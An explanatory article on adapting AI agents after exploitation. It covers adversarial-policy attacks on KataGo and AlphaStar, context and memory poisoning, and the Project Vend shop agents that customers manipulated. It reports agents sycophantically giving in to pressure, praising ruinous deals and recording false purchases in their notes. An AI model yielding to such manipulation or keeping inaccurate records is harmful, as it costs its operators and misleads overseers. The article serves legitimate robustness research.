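# Should deployed AI agents adapt within an episode after being repeatedly exploited?

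## What does it mean for an agent to adapt within an episode?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. It may play Go, steer a simulated robot, or work through a list of software tasks by running commands and reading their output. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In most current agents, a neural network implements the policy. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds to any given input.

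An exploit is a way for an opponent to make an agent do badly that relies on a specific flaw in the agent's behaviour and works repeatedly. An agent with a fixed policy, one that does not change with experience after deployment, will keep falling for the same exploit. An agent that changes its behaviour may escape it, but the opponent has some influence over how the agent changes because it supplies much of the experience behind the change.

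An episode is the stretch between two resets, during which the agent keeps what it has observed. An agent adapts within an episode when something it has observed since the last reset changes how it acts before the next one. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports experiments on small poker games in which an episode is a run of hands against one opponent, 800 in one set-up, and the agent carries its count of the opponent's actions from hand to hand. An episode might be one afternoon's session for a coding assistant, and it is a single game for a program that forgets everything after each game.

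An opponent can exploit an agent without playing well. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes attackers trained against simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The trained attacker, playing as the blocker, fell over in a contorted position and never stood up, but it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary trained blocker. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the same attacker, so it had been losing because it could see the blocker's body. An adversarial policy is a way of acting, often found by training, that beats one particular agent through ordinary legal moves without being strong in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers that beat Go programs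 but lose to human amateurs.

Both attacks relied on the victim's policy staying fixed. An attacker can treat a fixed victim as part of the environment, which turns the contest into a single-player problem that ordinary training can solve.

### Why the weights usually stay fixed

Most deployed models are fixed in this sense. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers freeze the weights before evaluation so that the safety tests describe the model they deploy. Gleave and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2019 for attacking fixed victims, which is that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

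*Memento-Skills* (2026) says frozen language-model agents are common because continual updates are expensive and complex. Updates also risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old abilities as it learns new ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes companies' workarounds, such as mixing old material with the new or training a thin layer of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Forgetting is a safety problem too, because a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned.

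According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights of an existing model ID and releases a changed model under a new one. The same page adds that components around the model, including safety classifiers, can change while the ID stays the same, so the service may still shift a little even though the network is fixed.

### How a fixed network can behave differently

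Fixed weights do not imply fixed behaviour. A network's output depends on its input, and the input can include a record of everything that has happened so far. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the policy as

π(action | observation, context), with the weights held constant,

where the context is whatever the system feeds the network besides the current observation: past moves and their results, instructions, retrieved notes. If the context grows, the choice of action can change. This is in-context adaptation. Run and Ding add a condition, that merely reading a prompt does not count, and the context has to carry evidence from which the model can improve its later decisions. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks in this way, and reports a hypothesis about how: that the network has come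 to run something like a learning algorithm each time it processes its input.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show how much the context can do. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, an attention layer gathers information from the context into a list of numbers, and a further layer multiplies that list by a weight matrix W. Let *a* be the list when some piece of context is missing, and *a* + *d* the list when it is present. With the context, the layer computes W(*a* + *d*). It would compute exactly the same thing without the context if its weights were W + ΔW, where

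ΔW = (W*d*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²,

because multiplying ΔW by *a* gives W*d*. Nothing on the machine performs this update. The output is simply the one that a small edit to the weights would have produced. The identity holds even for a network with random weights, though, so it cannot tell us that the context pushes behaviour in a useful direction. It does suggest that an opponent who writes part of the context has a lever of the same kind as someone who can make a small edit to the weights.

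### Four places where a response can occur

After an exploit, an agent or the people who run it can change its context, its weights, or its stored memory, or the developer can repair the agent between episodes.

| Place | How fast it acts | How long it lasts | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | At the next action | Until the reset, or until the text drops out of the context | Anyone whose moves or words the agent observes |
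| Weights | After a training step | Until someone restores the old weights | Anyone who supplies the inputs or feedback used for training |
| Stored memory | When the agent next retrieves the note | Across episodes, until someone deletes or replaces it | Anyone whose words or actions end up in a note, and anyone with access to the store |
| Developer's repair | After hours to months | Until the next version | The developer, and users indirectly through the data they leave |

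*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of adapting through context and through weights. In it, a fairly small language model attempted 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database, and carried its experience from task to task. Replaying earlier attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, the largest gain from any single method. Adding weight updates by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, raised it to 51.6%. The paper also cites a study by Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates beat context on an adversarial instruction-following task, so context's advantage may not hold when an agent faces an opponent.

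None of Mirtaheri and colleagues' four environments included an opponent trying to mislead the model, so their figures measure the benefit of adapting but leave out most of the risk. With past attempts in its context, the model saved effort by looking things up less often, but it also frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the current task. Adding reinforcement learning partly restored these checks. Skipping them would presumably help an attacker who can shape the agent's experience.

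Test-time training means updating a model's weights during use, on the inputs it is being asked to handle. How long an update lasts is a separate design choice from how it is made. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that restore the original weights after every input and others that let changes build up over a whole deployment. Frequent resets stop an error from spreading, while longer intervals let the agent reuse more of what it has learned but
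 also give the weights time to drift. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that someone can delete a bad document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A developer who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them, but this also discards the good changes. Niu and colleagues advise against lasting, large-scale updates where the feedback is poor or the old weights can't be restored.

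Agent memory sits between the two. The agent writes notes and retrieves them later, so it can keep a lesson after the reset without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on Mistral Large kept a memory of verdicts and corrections from its own work, and succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as the same kind of agent with a fixed set of documents to consult. The notes are readable, which makes them easier to inspect, but a poisoned note can cause harm long after the attacker has left.

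Developers' repairs are usually the slowest response, but developers can test them before the agent meets an opponent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a faster process, in which the company Cursor converts users' reactions to its coding model into rewards, retrains all the weights, tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. At that pace, a long working session could outlast a version of the model, and repairing an agent becomes harder to distinguish from letting it learn on the job. Users also influence the result, because their reactions are the training signal.

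### What an exploit costs

Game theory has a standard measure of how badly a strategy can fare. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The exploitability of the agent's strategy σ is

exploitability(σ) = max over τ of u(τ, σ) − v,

where τ ranges over everything the opponent could do, u(τ, σ) is the opponent's average winnings against σ, and v is the value of the game to the opponent, meaning what it would win on average if both sides played perfectly.

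For example, if a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is zero. Consider an agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock in half the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter, so they win 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round on average. Always playing rock would earn the opponent nothing, and always playing scissors would lose them 0.25 points a round. The agent's exploitability is therefore 0.25, and it can expect to lose 25 points over 100 rounds against an opponent who always plays paper.

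In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, so a fixed policy isn't necessarily exploitable. If every agent could play perfectly, there would be little reason to adapt except to win more against flawed opponents. Li and Huang start from this motive, since the perfect strategy is safe but gives up those extra winnings. In a game the size of Go, nobody can compute perfect play or the exploitability of an imperfect player. Wang and colleagues point out that an adversarial policy gives a lower bound on that exploitability, because the best possible attacker must do at least as well as any attacker already found.

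The measure is harder to apply outside such games. Gleave and colleagues note that in a partly cooperative activity like driving, even the best policy may be open to exploitation. For instance, a driver who always brakes to avoid a crash invites others to cut in (this example is not theirs). For a coding agent, there is no agreed value of the game to subtract, so researchers have to count failed tasks or successful attacks instead.

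A second measure, regret, is the gap between what a learner earned and what it would have earned by always making the single choice that was best in hindsight. The agent above lost 25 points over a hundred rounds in which its opponent always played paper. Playing scissors every time would have earned 100 points, so its regret is 125. This assumes that the opponent would have kept playing paper while losing every round, which is optimistic. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) therefore treats low regret and resistance to exploitation as separate goals, and presents an algorithm designed to achieve both.

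### Misleading play and falsified data

An opponent can turn an agent's learning against it by acting so that the agent draws a harmful lesson from true observations, or by falsifying the observations or rewards. Gleave and colleagues made a similar distinction for agents that do not learn. A pedestrian can step into the road and change what a car's camera records, but cannot alter individual pixels or make a building vanish.

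In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent might play paper for 20 rounds until the agent switches to scissors every time, and then play rock. The agent's record of the moves is accurate, and switching to scissors was correct at the time, but it raised the agent's exploitability from 0.25 to 1. Someone could instead falsify the record by tampering with the scores, so that the agent reads its losses with rock as wins and plays rock more often. This is a case of poisoning, which means planting false or misleading data in what an agent learns from.

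Tampering with feedback and strategic play call for different defences. A trustworthy scoreboard defeats tampering but does nothing about an opponent who plays paper now in order to play rock later. That opponent is limited to legal moves, though, and may have to give up points to set the trap. The distinction is less clear for language-model agents, because so much of what they observe is text. Suppose an agent's repair succeeded, but it reads a web page that says the repair failed. The agent has observed the page correctly, but if it takes the false statement as feedback, it is learning from falsified data, whatever the standing of the page.

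Whether a given agent should adapt depends on how much it would lose by staying fixed, by adapting, and by taking one of the alternatives. In the 100-round match, staying fixed loses 25 points. The agent that switches to scissors after 20 rounds has lost 5 points by then, and finishes 75 ahead if the opponent keeps playing paper, or 85 behind if the opponent moves to rock and the agent never reacts again. Switching to equal thirds after the same 20 rounds caps the expected loss at 5 points against any opponent, but gives up the chance of winning 80. Equal thirds looks so good because anyone can write down perfect play for rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can do that for a Go program or a coding agent, where the alternatives are things like stopping work, calling a person, or waiting for a repair while the losses continue.

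## What happens to a strong agent that never adapts?

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human, and its weights stay the same from one game to the next. Since its release in 2019, professionals and enthusiasts have played against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues chose it as a target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and one would expect millions of such games to have exposed any weakness that was easy to find. As far as the researchers knew, nobody in its years of public use had exploited the flaws they found.

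### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The attacker uses the same kind of network, but starts from random weights and learns from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues allowed themselves to run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but not to inspect its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least that much access.

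An untrained attacker would lose every game against a superhuman opponent and learn little. The researchers therefore started the attacker against early published versions of KataGo and moved it to a later version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the newest network playing without looking ahead, they gradually let that network look further ahead.

Looking ahead is the job of a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding about one position per "visit", and a program that makes more visits examines more of the future before it moves. From a position x, the search steps to whichever next position c has the highest

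V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions explored beyond c, p(c) is the network's probability for the move that leads to c, S is the number of positions explored from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has barely tried. On the opponent's turns, KataGo's search applies the same rule from the opponent's perspective, so it models the opponent as a copy of itself.

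The attacker's search uses this rule only on its own turns. On KataGo's turns, it draws a move from the real KataGo network's probabilities. Suppose a move loses to one good reply and wins against every other. Ordinary search rejects the move because a strong opponent would find the good reply. If the KataGo network gives that reply a probability of 5%, the attacker's search estimates the move's chance of winning at about 95%. The attacker can therefore choose moves that would be terrible against any other opponent.

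### How the ring falls

The first attacker won by getting the game to end early. A game of Go stops when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo without search would pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in force. The attacker would then pass too, and it won 99.9% of the games. The researchers added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When the researchers ran the same training against the patched program, it produced a quite different attack.

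In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it, which removes the whole group from the board. The second attacker induces KataGo to build a group in the shape of a ring, and then captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues annotate, the attacker played weak moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the attacker began to place a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, which any good player would consider dead. KataGo's stones grew around the square. From move 74 the attacker spent more than a hundred moves surrounding KataGo's ring from outside, using the apparently dead stones inside to help enclose it. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played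 for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like his have trouble judging groups that contain a loop, which are very rare in normal play. The researchers tested this by changing the colour of one stone to break a loop without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo then assessed the board very differently.

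The attack worked at every level of search the researchers tried. The results below are against the newest KataGo network at the time, without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits per move. The attacker used only 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help.

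Training the attacker took about 2,223 days on a single standard graphics processor, roughly 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Most of that was spent computing KataGo's moves during the games, and the attacker played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. An attacker therefore needs far less computing than its victim, but still much more than a hobbyist has.

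The attacker was still weak at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The researchers also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and was ranked as a novice.

### Does thinking longer help?

Search is the only adjustment KataGo makes during play. It can correct the network's initial evaluation of a position, and with unlimited search KataGo would never make a mistake. But the search responds only to the position on the board, so even in its tenth game against the same attacker, KataGo still searches as though it were playing itself.

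More search helps, up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker at 1,600 visits per move, and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in five of the ten positions with 50,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000. They conclude that a reasonable amount of search is worth having. The table shows the same tendency, although samples of 50 games are too small to separate 82% from 72%. A measured rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%.

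The attacker can also learn to counter the search. Its final version had trained against opponents making up to 131,072 visits, and its traps took more moves to close. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the fatal mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the attacker could capture the ring. In 25 wins by the earlier version against weaker search, the average was 6.4. If each player has three sensible options per turn, two extra moves multiply the number of continuations by nine. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five last-chance positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five. Even ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

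The search formula suggests why the returns are so poor. It favors moves that look good, and the network estimates who is winning at the end of each line. If the network misjudges rings, it wrongly rates the position as safe in every line that stops short of the capture. The search must happen to reach the capture before its estimates change, and the formula gives the moves leading there little priority.

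### The missing signal

An agent that changes its behaviour when things go wrong needs some sign that they are going wrong. For KataGo, a natural sign is its running estimate of its chance of winning. In the games it loses to the ring attack, this estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The last chance to save the ring has usually passed several moves before the collapse. Even an excellent emergency procedure that started as soon as the estimate fell below 50% would typically start too late to save the ring.

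Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 250 games in which KataGo faced the passing attack. After its final move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its winning margin at about 135 points, but it won only three of the games. The board positions contained enough information to predict this result, since the attacker's own network estimated the attacker's chance of winning the same games at 98.6%, close to the actual rate of 98.8%. Unlike KataGo's network, the attacker's had trained on games of this kind.

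So a useful lesson would have to come from earlier games. Even if KataGo misjudges a position, the final result shows whether it won. If a 99% estimate of winning were accurate, a program would lose two games in a row from such positions about once in 10,000 pairs of games. After two losses to the ring attack, a program that recorded only its own estimates and the final scores would have good reason to discount its estimates against this opponent. For KataGo, each game is a separate episode, and it keeps no such record after the reset.

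An agent that remembered its losses would still have to work out which moves caused them. In the annotated game, the game was lost at move 189, but play continued for another 109 moves, and a ring had been forming since move 20. Even with the full record, it is hard to work out that the shape of one group was to blame.

A cruder response might help. While studying how the attack developed, the researchers noticed that one very early version of KataGo often escaped it. That version didn't seem to recognize the trap, but it made a lot of defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. KataGo is usually far ahead in these games because the attacker gives up so much of the board to build the trap. A program that had twice lost from a "certain" win could therefore give up some of its lead to play more safely, without identifying the attack.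 These experiments don't test whether a strong program could do this for long before an attacker found a way around it.

### Would a changing victim be safe?

The attack may depend on KataGo not adapting. The attacker needed about a million games of training, and a victim that changed its play every few games would presumably be much harder to train against.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this when they tried their attackers on different versions of KataGo. An attack that worked on the newest version also worked well on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but poorly on a very early one. An attack on the very early version did poorly against both later ones. The passing attacker became so specialised to its final target that its win rate against the older program it had started on fell to around 22%. When the researchers retrained the ring attacker to beat a newer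 KataGo, its win rate against the previous one dropped from 97% to 56%.

The attacker also plays worse when its model of the victim is slightly wrong. It normally assumes that KataGo plays without search, even when KataGo searches. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in five of those losses it had at some point held a winning position and then blundered. The researchers replayed these five positions and let the attacker simulate some of KataGo's search. With enough simulation, it found the right move in all five.

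The ring attacker, which had only ever played KataGo, faced a harder test against two superhuman Go programs from other developers, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so its predictions were repeatedly wrong. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even these rates are remarkable for a player of novice strength, since the best humans almost never beat these programs. But they are far below its 97% win rate against KataGo, so switching to a different program appears to solve most of the problem.

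The low figures reflect the attacker's limitations more than the victims' strength. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then tried the idea by hand. He built a small group, let the program surround it, and surrounded the program's stones in turn. He made sure of the capture before the program reacted, and held enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, a version of KataGo that the team had no part in. According to *Human games*, the project's online record, the capture worked in the fifteenth game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a top human practically certain to beat anyone. He beat Leela Zero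 at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096.

So Leela Zero misjudges rings as well. It escaped the trained attacker because it made different moves before the ring formed, which the attacker had not learned to handle. A person who understands what the trap is for can adjust during the game. The flaw seems to be widespread. *Vision transformer*, another page from the project, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs that fall to ring attacks. It also describes a Go program that the team built on a different type of neural network to test whether the usual type was the cause. The original attack worked on that program as well.

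This limits what adaptation could achieve. A program that varied its openings, or switched at random between versions of itself, would probably disrupt an attacker that had learned particular sequences, but it would still lose to Pelrine as long as every version misjudged rings. Switching to the very early version that escaped by accident would make it play much worse against everyone else. To be safe from an attacker who understands the flaw, the program has to correct its judgement of rings or learn to avoid them. Meanwhile, people can play the same unchanged program repeatedly and adjust their strategy, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason to be careful with server rankings.

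KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, but new attackers have beaten the retrained versions. *Beyond the Board*, a follow-up by the same research group, reports a ring attacker that beat the KataGo network of December 2023 in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The group's *Positional adversarial training* describes a second attack on that network, which involves no ring. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason, and the attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. These results show that the weakness survived a year of targeted training, but they are about two years old, so they are a poor guide to how often a freshly trained attacker would beat the KataGo of 2026.

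### The same trick, several times in one game

Go programs usually get no second chance within a game, because one captured ring tends to decide it. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases in real time, and a player can survive a mistake and then repeat it. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program from the company DeepMind, beat two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) records that MaNa then won an exhibition match against a prototype that had trained for seven days and had to move a camera around the map as human players do, but it doesn't describe how he won.

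*Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, a column by Shamus Young in The Escapist, gives the fullest description of AlphaStar's loss to MaNa. AlphaStar had the larger army and was marching on MaNa's base when he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base and did minor damage. AlphaStar's whole army turned back, and MaNa flew his units away as it arrived. Each time the army set out again, he returned and it turned back, until he had built an army that could win. AlphaStar could have left a few units at home, built some fixed defences, or ignored the raids and continued its attack. Young was a spectator, but Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, also attributes the defeat to harassment that exposed a blatant failure to manage units sensibly.

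The explanation for KataGo's behaviour does not apply to AlphaStar, which could see both the raids and their effect. Each raid gave it more evidence about what the next would look like. It could also retain that evidence, since DeepMind's description of the network includes a component that carries information from one moment of the game to the next. Its behaviour could therefore in principle have changed with its weights fixed. An agent can evidently have both a memory and a clear signal and still repeat the same response, presumably because nothing in its training had rewarded it for responding differently the third time.

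How far this weakness reflects on AlphaStar in general is disputed. Korzekwa suspects that the main causes were the camera and the short training. The prototype seemed unwilling to split its forces, which makes sense if it could see only one part of the map at a time, and it had trained for half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. However, DeepMind rated the camera version almost as strong as the one that saw the whole map. That rating came from an internal leaderboard, which would not have revealed the weakness if no other agent in training ever tried this kind of raid. For the same reason, Korzekwa can't say whether the December agents would have been vulnerable to it too.

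Korzekwa also looked at what happened when DeepMind let AlphaStar play anonymously on the public European servers later in 2019. Players worked out which opponents were probably AlphaStar and shared recordings of the games. The agents won most of their games against very good players, but they sometimes blocked themselves into their own base, and they failed to change tactics when a strategy was not working. He could not tell whether longer training would have fixed this.

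## Do language-model agents learn from being exploited during a task?

AlphaStar carried information from one raid to the next but still sent its whole army home every time. A language-model agent has a more explicit record, since its context can hold a written log of its actions, their results and what people said about them. Suppose such an agent runs a shop, and a customer gets 30% off by claiming that a manager promised it. To avoid a second loss, the agent has to notice that the sale lost money, attribute the loss to the customer's claim rather than to a supplier's price, and change the right behaviour, for instance by checking with the manager before granting another discount. Raising every price would recover some of the money from honest customers, but the same claim would still work.

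The log is part of the model's input, so a line showing that the last discount lost $20 can make the agent less likely to grant another. But the log also contains the agent's own message granting that discount, and a model trained to continue text tends to produce more of what it has just read, which can make another discount more likely. The model's training largely determines which effect is stronger.

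### An agent trained to adapt

The clearest success comes from small card games. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*, trained a transformer to adapt to unfamiliar opponents without changing its weights. They first generated a varied set of opponents. Some followed randomly chosen strategies. Others came from successive stages of an algorithm that gradually learns to play a game almost perfectly, so they ranged from very weak to very strong.

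Against each opponent, the researchers trained a separate agent by ordinary reinforcement learning and saved the whole history of its training. They then trained the transformer to predict the actions in these histories, by minimising

−Σ log M(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, Iₜ),

where aₜ is the action the learner took at step t, Iₜ is what it could see at that point, hₜ₋₁ is everything that had happened before, and M is the probability the transformer gives to that action. The learner plays badly early in each history and better later on, so the transformer can predict its actions well only by reproducing the improvement. When it meets a new opponent, its own games fill the context and its play improves as the record grows.

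The researchers tested the transformer on two simplified forms of poker, Kuhn and Leduc, and on a bidding game called Goofspiel, with two and three players. The opponents included about 30 from the training set and 20 new random ones. The transformer won more than the equilibrium strategy, which is the equivalent of playing each move a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors. It also adapted faster than a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that had to start afresh against each opponent, although in three-player Goofspiel that algorithm caught up after about 500 interactions with the random opponents. In Kuhn poker, the transformer came close to the best possible response.

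When both of its opponents played the equilibrium strategy, leaving it nothing to exploit, the transformer did worse in Leduc poker and Goofspiel by adapting than it would have done by playing that strategy itself.

These games also make the three steps unusually easy because the agent receives an exact score, knows who its opponents are, and faces opponents that never change strategy, so a response that works keeps working. Li and colleagues leave the study of learning opponents to future work and expect that exploiting them safely will require new methods. Li and Huang's 2026 poker agent belongs to the same line of research.

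General-purpose language models have had no such training, and they can detect a pattern in another player's moves without adapting to it. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round games against simple programmed players. In one game, both players gained by choosing the same option, but each preferred a different one. The programmed player alternated between the two options, while GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's moves, it predicted the alternation, and when they made it predict before each choice, it began to alternate too. In another game, GPT-4 overreacted to a single betrayal. It never cooperated again, even though its partner cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are better evidence that detection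 and adaptation are separable than of how current models play.

### A shop that kept giving discounts

The best-documented field case is Project Vend. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put a language model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop's full history was too long for its context window, so the agent kept notes.

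The agent's customers were Anthropic employees, and many tried to trick it. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that customers talked the agent into issuing discount codes, which other customers then used to argue down prices it had already quoted. It also gave items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. The agent called this an excellent point and, after further discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

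Here a customer had already done the first two steps for the agent by pointing out the loss and its cause. The agent chose a sensible change, but it didn't last. The decision may have dropped out of the agent's context, since Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial challenges in this version. Or the agent may still have had the decision in context but given in to the next polite request. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree with customers.

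In a later incident, an agent failed at the earlier steps. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. People usually tried to fool each deployment several times a day. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" and sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. This left him with $49,000 of credit for nothing, and the agent praised the deal as brilliant.

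After someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and later canceled orders. So it could do the arithmetic, but only did so when prompted. It still got the attribution wrong, because in the same message it described Ben's $1,000 as a major cash injection and warned that the shop might go bankrupt without it. At a customer's request, the agent had been rating each person's trustworthiness in its messages, and it had given Ben 10 out of 10.

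Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal, and asking them to consider whether a plan was feasible, often corrected their behavior. This suggests that the agents frequently had the information and ability they needed but weren't prompted to use them. A scheduled check of the accounts might serve as a prompt. In these examples, though, the reminders came from Andon Labs' staff or friendly customers, and an agent that is being exploited cannot count on a customer to remind it.

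Some attribution errors were beyond the model's control. Slack originally showed the agents only a user's name, so people made profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could not have told the impostor from the employee by their names, even by studying its log carefully. A person had to approve the final purchase, and no order went through.

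### What improved, and what deserves the credit

By December 2025 the shop was doing much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase. The agent had been switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It had new instructions, a database of customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and a display that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before placing an order. These changes overlapped, so the profit figures can't show how much each contributed.

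Anthropic names forced procedures among the most effective changes to the shop agent. When a customer requested a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time before replying. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Showing the agent its purchase costs presumably helped it notice losses. But the procedure required no learning from the agent, since people had studied its failures and written the lesson into its instructions. Much of the recovery between the two phases therefore came from developers fixing the agent while the shop stayed open.

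One addition was a second agent that acted as chief executive, partly to stop the shopkeeper's indiscriminate discounts. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full revenue. The executive refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. An agent that learned only to refuse discounts would have the same problem, because the underlying flaw was giving in to pressure, and customers could press for something else.

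Part of the improvement may reflect fewer requests for deals, since Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of asking and had moved on to other tricks. One person claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and the agent ended up announcing that an employee had won the job. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who ran a machine in their newsroom, also found ways to get free goods. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, puts the losses in offices and newsrooms at over $1,000.

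Reports from 2026 are mixed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson as doubting that humans could run the original machine much better. Petersson has an interest in saying so, but he also said that the agents do worse in more complicated businesses. When about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to trick a newer agent, it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. This is encouraging evidence that the agent can resist a first attempt, but it doesn't show what the agent would do after a successful one. The same agent lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought in its notes when they weren't, so it would have learned from a false record if it had later reviewed those notes to find out what went wrong.

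Agents also still have trouble retaining lessons. In August 2026, Luna, a Claude-based agent that manages Andon Labs' San Francisco store, fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself, and needed a reminder. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report that Luna repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. Nobody was trying to exploit Luna in either case, which should have made these lessons easier to retain.

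### When the record makes things worse

In a shop, researchers have little control over what is in the agent's context, but in laboratory experiments they can insert errors there and measure what the model does next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

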